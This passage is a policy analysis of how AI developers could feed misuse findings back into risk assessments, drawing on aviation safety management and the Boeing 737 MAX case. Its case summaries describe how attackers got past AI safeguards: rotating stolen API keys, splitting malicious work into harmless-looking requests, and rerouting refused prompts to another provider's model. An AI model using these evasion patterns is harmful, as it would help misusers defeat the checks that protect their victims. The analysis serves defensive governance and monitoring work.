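| Check that everyone completed these steps | Internal auditor | Board committee |

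## How airlines and aircraft makers feed monitoring back into risk assessment

US aviation law requires an airline to repeat its risk assessment process for the affected part of its operation if monitoring reveals a hazard it had overlooked or a safety measure that does not work. This duty is part of the airline's safety management system (SMS), a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. By contrast, the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not name anyone who must take a misuse finding back to the risk assessment.

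The international standard for these systems is Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex and explains how to apply it in its *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859). The US version is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. Part 5 has covered airlines since 2018, as Niles notes in *FAA Issues Final SMS Rule*.

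### The loop in Part 5

Section 5.5 of the regulation (eCFR, *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*) requires a safety management system to have four components. The safety policy sets measurable objectives and defines who is accountable for what. Safety risk management identifies hazards, assesses the risks and designs controls. Safety assurance collects information to check whether those controls work. Safety promotion trains staff and informs them of hazards and procedural changes.

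Safety assurance is the most active of the four components of a safety management system in daily operation, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). Once the FAA has approved an operation, staff mainly use the earlier hazard analysis as a reference for where to gather data. An AI developer could use its pre-release assessment in the same way.

Suppose an airline flies to a mountain airport and has assessed the risk that crews will come in too high or too fast. Its control is a rule that pilots must abandon the landing unless the aircraft is stable at 1,000 feet. Data from routine flights later show that many crews land anyway. Part 5 then works as follows:

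1. Section 5.71 requires the airline to collect and analyse the data that reveal the problem.
2. Under section 5.73(a), the airline assesses its performance against its objectives and identifies the rule as an ineffective control.
3. Section 5.73(b) obliges it to use its risk management process. Section 5.51(d) lists ineffective controls and newly found hazards among the occasions for doing so.
4. Under sections 5.53 and 5.55, the airline analyses these landings again and designs a better control, perhaps a cockpit warning. It must judge whether the risk would be acceptable with the new control before introducing it.
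5. Section 5.75 requires a process for correcting the deficiency. Monitoring continues and now covers the warning as well.

This trigger is lower than the EU Code's because Part 5 does not require the finding to have "materially undermined" the earlier assessment. But the resulting review can be much smaller: the airline re-examines landings at one airport, whereas a near miss under the Code can require a developer to repeat the full assessment of a model. A developer with hundreds of misuse cases a year would probably find many small reviews easier to sustain than repeated full assessments.

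Part 5 is weaker on timing. It requires the executive in charge to review safety performance "regularly" but sets no deadline for returning a finding to risk management. Its rules on records are stricter, requiring the airline to keep monitoring results for at least five years and risk assessment results for as long as the related risk control remains relevant.

In April 2024 the FAA extended Part 5 to charter operators, air tours and many aircraft manufacturers, including companies that hold both a type certificate, which approves a design, and a production certificate, which allows them to build it. Existing holders had to submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and must have a working system by 28 May 2027. NAFA's *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators* counts 65 design and production certificate holders covered by the change, 15 of which were already in a voluntary FAA programme. The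 change brought US rules closer to Annex 19, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations*.

Including manufacturers matters because they write the original safety analysis of an aircraft, while airlines collect most of the evidence about how it flies. AI has a similar division when other companies build products on a developer's model. Section 5.57 addresses the division in aviation by requiring a company that identifies a hazard in its operating environment to notify others who contribute to the safety of its products and services and could reduce the risk. The FAA also widened its definition of a hazard to include conditions that could cause an incident, not only an accident (FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024)).

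### Data, staff reports and alert levels

Airlines need several sources of information because each misses something. Flight data monitoring software searches recordings of ordinary flights for events such as hard landings or late turns, including ones that crews never mention. Part 5 does not name this technique, but it is a common way to meet its requirement to monitor operations. Audits show whether staff follow procedures. Neither source explains well why a competent person made a mistake, so airlines also need reports from staff.

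Section 5.71(a)(7) requires a confidential system where employees can report hazards and concerns and propose improvements "without concern of reprisal". This protection is limited, because the safety policy must also define unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for discipline. A manufacturer that holds both the type and production certificates for a product must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months.

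The United States also has a national reporting system, which NASA runs. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes using it after he clipped a corner of controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, so he thought he had been cleared to enter. Position data would have shown that he entered the airspace, but not why. According to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, the reports go to NASA instead of the regulator, and NASA removes names before others see the reports.

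An airline also has to decide when a change in its data deserves attention. ICAO's manual recommends tracking measures called safety performance indicators and setting alert levels, which are values that prompt an investigation. One method in the manual sets these levels using the average and standard deviation of earlier readings. An alert occurs when one reading is more than three standard deviations above the average, two consecutive readings are more than two above it, or three consecutive readings are more than one above it.

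For example, an airline might have averaged 10 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings, with a standard deviation of 2. One month at 17 would cause an alert, and so would three months in a row at 12.5, 13 and 12.8, although none of those three would cause one alone. Part 5 requires measurable objectives but does not mention indicators or alert levels, so a US airline could comply with a less formal method.

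Alerts are useful only if someone has the power to act on them. Section 5.25 requires the company to have an accountable executive who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and is ultimately responsible for safety performance. The executive must order action when safety performance is substandard. Section 5.23(b) requires the company to identify which levels of management may accept a risk.

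### The Boeing 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash

The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can update its estimate of a risk and still do too little to reduce it. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

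On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when the controls force the nose down in this way. The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA also decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

FAA staff then estimated that, without a redesign, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The estimate already accounted for the directive and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly.

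The FAA form containing the estimate appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a hearing. The form also calls the fleet's risk "sufficiently low" for flights to continue until airlines had the new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. The committee dates the analysis to 3 December and its presentation to an FAA review board to 11 December, but the FAA said in written answers that the board had seen it on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February.

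Both statements could appear on one form because the figure of 15 crashes assumed that nobody would fix the software, while the board was considering only a few months with a small fleet. In a rough calculation, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would total about 230 aircraft-years, which implies roughly a 2% chance of another crash before the fix.

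But the MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service. If the fleet had grown steadily to about 240 aircraft by then, it had flown only about 170 aircraft-years. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggested one more than 50 times higher than the estimate implied. The decision to keep the MAX flying therefore depended on the directive removing nearly all of the risk.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond in time. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing could find no record of sharing this result with the FAA. Other things being equal, the expected number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of pilots who fail, so assuming that five in 100 would fail, instead of one, would have raised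 the estimate to about 75 crashes.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft in the five months after the first crash. On 14 February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed the committee's leaders, and the FAA described the accident as a "one-off". Bahrami later told investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the analysis.

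On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators in China, Britain, France and elsewhere grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA waited until 13 March, when flight data and a part from the wreckage linked the two crashes. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that the agency later worked with Boeing, other regulators and review panels to identify seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents.

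In its written answers to the committee, the FAA said the analysis was only one of its decision-making tools and that it had acted immediately by issuing the directive and requiring a redesign. That is a fair defence of what it did in early November, when it knew little, but a weaker one of its decisions after the analysis. By then the directive was the main protection, and the estimate of its effect depended on an assumption about pilots.

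The committee's report came from its Democratic staff, but less partisan reviews also found problems. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA's guidance on assessing risk after an accident was out of date and lacked quantified data on human behaviour, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The review also found that the FAA had delayed the grounding to get better data, and had not overridden its own staff's recommendations. The FAA accepted all seven of the Inspector General's recommendations, which HSToday lists and which include documenting how the FAA makes decisions such as whether to ground a fleet.

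A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the method behind the 2018 estimate. The FAA declined to discuss that estimate with the panel (The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*).

The case does not show whether Part 5 works, because Part 5 does not bind the FAA and did not yet cover manufacturers. But Boeing had voluntarily developed an SMS before the 2024 rule, Runway Girl Network reports, so having such a system does not guarantee good decisions. The FAA's decision lacked a firm end date. In November 2018 a Boeing official told pilots that the new software might take about six weeks, but the aircraft was still grounded 22 months later. An AI developer that keeps a model available while it builds a better classifier takes a similar risk, and should decide in advance how long to accept it.

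### The same system at an AI developer

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power to the whole life cycle of an AI system. It encourages developers to do risk management work before the final training run, to reduce the burden around that run. They would still need to feed monitoring back into their risk assessments after release, because released models can show unexpected abilities and cause kinds of incidents that nobody anticipated, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out.

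The parts of an airline's system have fairly close counterparts at a developer:

| In aviation | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Chief executive, with a risk officer who runs the process |
| Measurable safety objective | The most misuse risk that the developer will accept |
| Flight data monitoring | Automated screening of conversations, including a random sample |
| Confidential staff reports | Reports from investigators, testers and contractors that a safeguard or an estimate is wrong |
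| Audit | A check that classifiers are running everywhere the assessment assumes |
| Indicator with an alert level | The share of test jailbreaks that get past a classifier each week |
| Ineffective control | A classifier that attackers have learned to avoid |
| New hazard | A path to harm that no threat model includes |
| Return to risk management | A reassessment of the affected threat model |

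The duty in section 5.73(b) would be the easiest part to copy. A Framework could name an officer who must reopen a threat model whenever monitoring reveals a failed safeguard or a path the threat model omits. In the hypothetical payroll case, the attack through a software supplier would go back to the assessors even if no law required a report. They could add that path without repeating every biology and persuasion test on the AI model.

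Alert levels would also help if they were based on testing a classifier every week with the same number of fresh jailbreak attempts, or on checking a random sample of constant size. The number of banned accounts would be a worse basis on its own, because it also depends on how hard investigators look. If 4% of attempts succeed on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, three weeks in a row above 5% would prompt a review. The developer would have to keep the attempts about equally difficult and recalculate the average after a major change to the classifier.

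Protected reporting should cover more than breaches of company policy. Under Part 5, the FAA's safety management regulation, an employee may report a hazard even if everyone has followed the rules. At an AI developer, such reports could include a contractor's concern about missing safeguards. Developers could send regulators summaries of these concerns instead of every report, much as aircraft manufacturers send summaries to the FAA every six months.

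### Limits of the comparison

Criminals who misuse AI adapt to safeguards, whereas aviation hazards such as icing mostly do not respond to what an airline does. Criminals test a new classifier and change their prompts until something works, so a safeguard can pass an assessment and fail soon afterwards. The past average of detected misuse is also a less reliable baseline than its equivalent in aviation, because a fall may mean that attackers have become better at hiding. A developer should therefore investigate unexplained falls as well as rises.

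Aviation covers security against hijackers and saboteurs in Annex 17, separately from safety in Annex 19. A safety management system is a good model for making sure that evidence reaches assessors, but AI developers need methods from security to predict what an intelligent opponent will try next.

Investigators of AI misuse also lack testimony from the attacker, who usually knows the most about what happened. A pilot who makes a mistake usually wants to prevent the next one, and may report it if the system offers protection, but an extortionist won't explain how they avoided detection, even if promised confidentiality. Protected reporting can gather what staff, customers and victims know, but investigators still have to reconstruct what the attacker did.

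AI companies also lack shared data. Airlines that fly the same type of aircraft can compare experience, whereas each AI company mainly sees misuse of its own models. An attacker can use one company's model to write malware and another's to choose victims, so neither company sees the whole attack. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* suggests an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which companies, regulators and researchers would look for problems before they cause harm. It also proposes a report button in every AI product. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws four lessons from voluntary safety measures in aviation and directs most of its recommendations to industry consortia.

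Legal risk is a serious obstacle to sharing. More than 120 organisations back SAFE, a proposed framework for reporting incidents involving AI agents. It would require a confidential report within four business days and public preliminary findings within 30 days. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* objects that SAFE has no independent body like NASA to hold the reports, and that it neither waives penalties nor removes identities. Regulators and victims would keep their legal rights, so a company's own report could be used against it in court. The objection is strong, but full immunity would be hard to justify when a company's negligence had injured someone outside it. Protecting individual employees from reprisal is easier to defend, and a developer can do it without waiting for legislation.

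The FAA could ground the 737 MAX with a single order because it decides whether aircraft may fly in the United States. AI models do not need a comparable certificate before release, so the EU's AI Office has to build its case for restricting a model after the model is on the market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA's. But the MAX had passed certification, so even with testing before release, regulators would still have to decide what to do when later evidence contradicts the test results.

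An AI developer can respond faster than Boeing could. It can change a classifier or restrict access for all users of its own service within hours, while the 737 MAX needed new software, regulatory approval and pilot training. A temporary restriction is therefore much less disruptive than grounding an aircraft, which weakens the argument for waiting until the evidence is complete. The developer loses this advantage if it has published the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that other people already run.

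## Turning misuse cases into evidence a risk assessment can use

AI developers publish detailed accounts of how people misuse their models, but most are narratives that each leave out different facts, which makes the cases hard to compare. Before an assessor can use a case, someone has to record it in a standard format, mark what is missing and note how the developer discovered the misuse.

### What developers publish about misuse

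OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It has since moved towards shorter reports on fewer cases. OpenAI presented ten cases together in June 2025, but a year later its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered only two groups of accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a set of Cambodian scams, covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and a single propaganda campaign, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations.

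Anthropic published general threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, as well as Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts. Google published at least four threat reports between January 2025 and May 2026, including Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The May 2026 report drew on both the use of Google's Gemini models and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore see both sides of some attacks, which most AI developers can't. Microsoft also investigates attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026 its threat intelligence team described attackers using hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware, and Anthropic later reported that the Russian espionage group in its own case had used the same method.

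These reports contain few of the totals that an assessor needs to calculate a rate. OpenAI's June 2026 report does not include the number of accounts in either group. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because investigators had enough detail to classify the techniques. They do not give the total number of bans, which is at least 832. Accounts that Anthropic closed after a message or two are probably missing from the study. If so, the study's median of 16 techniques per account is higher than the median for all banned accounts.

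Anthropic came closer to a usable total in September 2026, when it described a search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it did not publish how many accounts or conversations it searched, or how many of the 35 worried its staff.

Anthropic publishes some failures of its safeguards. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied with an operator's requests over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic can publish only the failures it discovers, so the published cases exclude any it missed.

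### A record for each case

OpenAI comes closest to using a fixed format for public reports of misuse cases. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the main headings for each case are actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact. By August, OpenAI was separating AI activity from non-AI activity, which helps readers judge how much the model mattered. A risk assessment needs more fields than these.

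| Field | What the investigator writes | Question it answers in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and skill | Who acted, and what they could already do | Who can carry out this attack? |
| Target | Whom they attacked, and how many | How often does an attacker try, and who suffers? |
| Stage of the attack | How far they got | Which step stops most attackers? |
| Model's contribution | What the model did, and which decisions people made | Which steps does the model make easier? |
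| Without the model | What the actor could have done with other tools | How much risk does the model add? |
| Safeguard | What it blocked or missed, and what the actor did next | How well do safeguards work against real attackers? |
| Outcome | Damage and victims | How likely is success, and how severe is the harm? |
| Confidence | How sure the investigator is of each fact, and why | How far should this case move an estimate? |
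| Detection | The signal or tip that exposed the case | Which similar cases would the developer miss? |
| Model version | The exact model and product | Does the evidence apply to the current model? |
| Dates | First activity, detection and ban | How often do attempts occur, and how long do they go unnoticed? |

The form also needs space for a plain description of the method, and the developer needs a threat model to compare that description with. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

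Each record should cover one operation, however many accounts it involved. In Anthropic's September cases, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while another account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Counting accounts would count the Bangladeshi operator as 29 people and the reseller's customers as one.

Each fact in a case should have its own confidence rating, because one case often mixes strong and weak evidence. For example, OpenAI banned accounts used to run a romance scam against Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. An investigator could mark each fact as seen directly, claimed by the attacker or confirmed by someone else.

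The hardest field to complete is what the actor could have done without the model. Anthropic considers speed, scale and depth when judging how much AI has helped an attacker, and an investigator could write a line on each. Refusals sometimes provide better evidence. In October 2025 a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, though almost nobody had looked at them. The operators evidently did not need ChatGPT to launch the campaign, but the case doesn't show whether its help would have made them more effective.

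A refusal can also make a safeguard look more effective than it was. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. But recording only the block would mislead an assessor, so it would be much more useful to record that the request then moved to another model.

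### One published case in the form

In spring 2026 a hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude to help attack European political organisations. The attacker wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The attacker rotated the stolen keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. The attacker also exploited a flaw in the reinstallation process of WordPress, a common website system, to create administrator accounts on at least four sites, and used stolen records and data from older breaches to build a search engine where people could look up individuals linked to a political movement by name.

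| Field | What Anthropic published | What it left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and skill | One French speaker, working alone | Skill before using AI |
| Target | 42 organisations, including parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers | Number of attempts on each |
| Stage of the attack | Every stage from finding weak points to publishing stolen data | Why some attacks failed |
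| Model's contribution | Claude helped write the WordPress attack and the search engine; AI agents worked with little supervision | Which other AI models took part, and what each did |
| Without the model | A general statement that such campaigns used to need teams | Any estimate for this attacker |
| Safeguard | Stolen keys hid the attacker among real customers | Whether Claude or a classifier refused anything |
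| Outcome | Access inside at least 14 targets; an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of stolen data | Financial losses, and harm to the people exposed |
| Confidence | Nothing | The whole field |
| Detection | Nothing | The whole field |
| Model version | Only that cases in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models | Which model this attacker used |
| Dates | Spring 2026, with a month on stolen keys | First activity, detection and ban |

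Every field in the record has a gap. Anthropic's own assessors can presumably ask the investigators for the missing facts, but assessors at other companies cannot fill them in. Some of the gaps seem avoidable. In another case from the same report, which involved bird flu research, Anthropic named the two models involved, explained that its classifiers had kept the researcher on weaker models, and judged that Claude's help had been mostly clerical.

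It would be a mistake to divide 14 by 42 and enter a one-in-three chance of success in a threat model, because the attacker may have tried many times against each target, and Anthropic selected the case for being notable. The case is better evidence about scale. The hypothetical ransomware assessment in the opening section assumed that each group would attack five firms a year, but here one person went after 42 organisations in what seems to have been a few months. This shows that a lone attacker can work at this pace, though one case is weak evidence of the average pace.

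Anthropic is also unclear about how new the method was. It describes the WordPress flaw as previously undocumented, but later writes that no operation in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. Both could be true, since a new flaw can be of a familiar type. An assessor would still have to ask Anthropic before deciding whether to correct a number or add a path.

### Cases that developers are less likely to see

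Developers find most misuse where they have chosen to look. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to stop novices from learning to make known weapons, so it did little to stop two researchers who used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins. Anthropic banned them for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. If they had worked in a permitted country, the company might never have recorded the case. Anthropic also learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a tip by the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. A new classifier or informant can therefore increase the number of recorded cases even when attackers have changed nothing.

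Careless and unskilled people are easier to catch. Anthropic observes that openly malicious intent often suggests an unsophisticated actor, since a more capable one can make each request look like ordinary research. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the attacker split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Guru and colleagues found that skill correlates only weakly with the rest of their risk score, but if the most skilled attackers mostly escape detection, the correlation among all attackers may differ from the one among those who are caught.

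Nobody can monitor a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs privately. According to OpenAI, the Chinese operation against Takaichi was part of a wider programme that used locally run Chinese models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work on Claude but did not stop the surveillance. The record for such a case should mark the outcome as continuing.

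Attackers also divide their work among several providers, which OpenAI saw more often in 2025. A Chinese studio that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were fake. Claude wrote the messages sent from the fake profiles, about 2.4 million in two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio hired to make video calls, and an image model produced the profile pictures. The image model's provider may have seen only a customer generating many portraits.

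AI may also have contributed less to an operation than its public output suggests. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that a fake research centre run by Russians published a lot of original work by people in Latin America, who apparently did not know who they were working for.

Investigators can also miss outcomes when they detect misuse early. Anthropic often sees a propaganda campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and loses sight of it once it goes live. If investigators close the accounts during preparation, they should record the outcome as unknown, not as "no harm". Statistical methods can partly correct for missed cases, but only if investigators have recorded how they found the cases they did catch.

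### Privacy and sharing between companies

Investigators can complete a record only while the conversations still exist, and Anthropic doesn't keep conversations from some customers. The platform behind the chikungunya request sent traffic through a service whose conversations weren't kept, and its users kept reaching Claude through that service after Anthropic had banned the accounts it could find. Anthropic now thinks it must retain some data to offer its most advanced biological abilities safely.

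One good reason to limit retention is that conversations contain private information from people who have done nothing wrong. When the Chinese company Xiaomi replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude to produce training data, Anthropic received names, contact details and company information from hundreds of people who had never chosen to use its models.

A developer can reduce this conflict by keeping case records for longer than conversations. For example, it could delete routine conversations after 30 days and keep an anonymous case record for years. Guru and colleagues worked from written summaries of each account's activity and removed identifying details before they published their analysis. With a 30-day limit, though, investigators who discovered a six-month campaign would see only its last month of conversations and could badly misjudge when it began.

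Companies already share information about individual attackers. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign, and Anthropic told other AI companies how the dating apps had used their models. Much of what they share is indicators such as web addresses and account names, which help another company find and ban the same people. These indicators are of little use to an assessor, who needs to know how the attack worked, what the model contributed and which safeguard failed. Developers could share those details without naming anyone.

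They would also need a shared case number to avoid counting an operation twice. Two OpenAI reports and one Anthropic report from 2026 describe Chinese operators who harassed or monitored the same dissident, known online as Teacher Li. Outsiders cannot tell whether these were separate operations or parts of one.

A shared scale would make outcomes easier to compare. Both companies rate propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far the content spreads. OpenAI put its two June operations in the lowest category, and Anthropic did the same with the Kenyan one. The companies use no equivalent scale for hacking in these reports.

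Some details should stay confidential. Anthropic did not name the countries, institutions or biological agents in its biology cases because doing so could endanger working scientists. It shared its findings on the chikungunya platform privately with the other AI companies affected and with government authorities, which seems the right approach for cases like this.

### Rules for sorting cases

The closest thing to a published rule for sorting misuse cases is Guru and colleagues' score, which places attackers in low, medium, high and critical tiers. It helps developers decide which cases to investigate first. But the threat model may have predicted exactly what a critical-tier attacker did and missed the path that a clumsy low-tier attacker found. A developer therefore needs separate rules for deciding what a case means for its risk assessment.

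Investigators should first decide whether a case needs an immediate response. It does if any of these is true:

- Someone is in danger, or an attack is still under way.
- The attacker still has working access, such as a stolen key.
- Other people could easily repeat the attacker's way around a safeguard.
- The law may require a report within days.

The response has to be fast. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Every case should also go through a second check. It reopens the threat model if any of these is true:

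- The attacker followed a path that the threat model omits, and the same path could lead to a harm severe enough for the developer's Framework to cover.
- The case contradicts a written assumption.
- A safeguard that the assessment relies on failed, was not running or only sent the attacker to another tool.
- The model gave help that testers had concluded it could not give.
- Someone came close to causing a catastrophe, even once.

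All other cases wait for the next scheduled review, where they add to the developer's counts of attempts and outcomes.

Without the condition about severity, assessors would have to reopen a threat model for every romance scam, because no threat model mentions them. Assumptions differ in how easily a case can contradict them. A single case can disprove the assumption that a lone attacker cannot do something, but one unusually active attacker does not disprove an estimate of how active attackers are on average.

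Under these rules, the Kenyan campaign, which produced batches of 50 posts and reached no real audience, would wait for the next review. The hacktivist case would need an immediate response, because the stolen keys still worked and the victims needed a warning. The developer would also need to reopen its threat model if it had assumed that attacks on dozens of organisations require a team. The chikungunya request would be grounds for reopening any assessment that treated a blocked prompt as the end of an attempt.

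Investigators will often be unsure of the fact that determines how a case should be handled. They should have a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to settle it. If they can't, and the possible harm is severe, the developer should reopen the threat model anyway, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed warning. Several weak cases can also provide stronger evidence together, so if three cases awaiting review involve the same unexpected method, an assessor should look at them together without waiting for the scheduled date.

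The risk officer should reread a random sample of the cases that investigators have left for the next review. An overworked team may tend to defer too many cases, and the sample would show whether any of them should have reopened a threat model.

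## Which parts of a threat model field evidence can change

An assessor who receives a misuse case has to work out which part of the threat model it affects. Evidence from use can readily change some parameters, but it will hardly change others, such as the likelihood of a mass-casualty attack, however many cases investigators collect. The difference is easiest to see in threat models that put a number on every step.

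### From a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build such a model. It defines each scenario by a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Its categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so it models only a few that are realistic and that AI seems likely to affect. For each scenario, it estimates the four factors in the opening section's formula: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step, and damage. It estimates attackers and attempts separately because AI can attract new criminals and also let existing ones work faster.

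The researchers begin with a baseline for attackers who have no useful AI, based on past incidents and published statistics. For ransomware attacks on small firms, their best guesses for the attacker's chance of success were 50% for running malicious code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting the files. Multiplying these gives about 32%, before counting the other steps. The ranges were wide, from 20% to 90% for running the code, and the researchers warned that their sources were weak. A computer repeatedly draws values from such ranges to estimate the spread of possible damage.

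They then estimate the same parameters for attackers who use AI. Because direct data are scarce, they rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts judge how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if a given task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links test scores to parameters. When a new AI model comes out, a developer can test it and get new estimates without consulting the experts again.

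Incident reports could serve the same purpose, but Murray and colleagues leave them out for now because there are too few and they may reveal little about new AI models. The method therefore has no regular way to incorporate evidence of misuse. If investigators found that attackers were completing a step twice as often as the benchmark scores implied, someone would have to notice the conflict and revise the link between scores and success rates by hand.

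### Results from nine cyber scenarios

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of them, the best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected yearly damage, most of all for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, so a developer that tracked only attempts would miss much of the change.

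Estimated damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. One explanation in the study is that AI tools sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the estimation process, which gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so excluded some of the highest values.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed with each other more about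 these quantities than about probabilities. Misuse evidence could be especially useful for estimating these quantities, because investigators can count at least some attempts.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### A phishing network, node by node

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to combine evidence from many sources. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and arrows show which nodes affect which others. When someone enters an observation at one node, software recalculates the probabilities at the rest.

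One case study covers AI-assisted phishing. The attacker nodes in its threat model include how well AI writes, who the attackers are and how credible the message is. The defender nodes include email filtering and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens the malicious email. Capability tests could supply the probabilities for some nodes, while threat intelligence and studies of employees could supply others.

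The following simplified version has four nodes and invented numbers:

1. **AI writing:** there is a 40% chance that the attackers' AI model writes as well as a real colleague would.
2. **Credibility:** an email is convincing 80% of the time if the AI model writes that well, and 30% of the time if it doesn't.
3. **Filtering:** the company's filter misses 30% of convincing emails and 10% of clumsy ones.
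4. **Outcome:** employees open 50% of the convincing emails that reach them and 10% of the clumsy ones.

With these numbers, employees open 8% of the attackers' emails. Investigators then pick one email to follow, and an employee opens it.

| Node | Before | This email | The same attackers' next email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model writes as well as a colleague | 40% | 61% | 61% |
| The email is convincing | 50% | 94% | 60.5% |
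| The email gets past the filter | 20% | 100% | 22% |
| An employee opens it | 8% | 100% | 9.5% |

If an employee opens an email written by the AI model, the email was probably convincing, because employees rarely open clumsy ones. This makes it more likely that the model writes well, which slightly raises the chance that someone opens the next email.

The update is valid only if the investigators would have learned what happened to the email whether or not an employee opened it. If they hear only about emails that employees open, they learn nothing new from the fact that someone opened this one.

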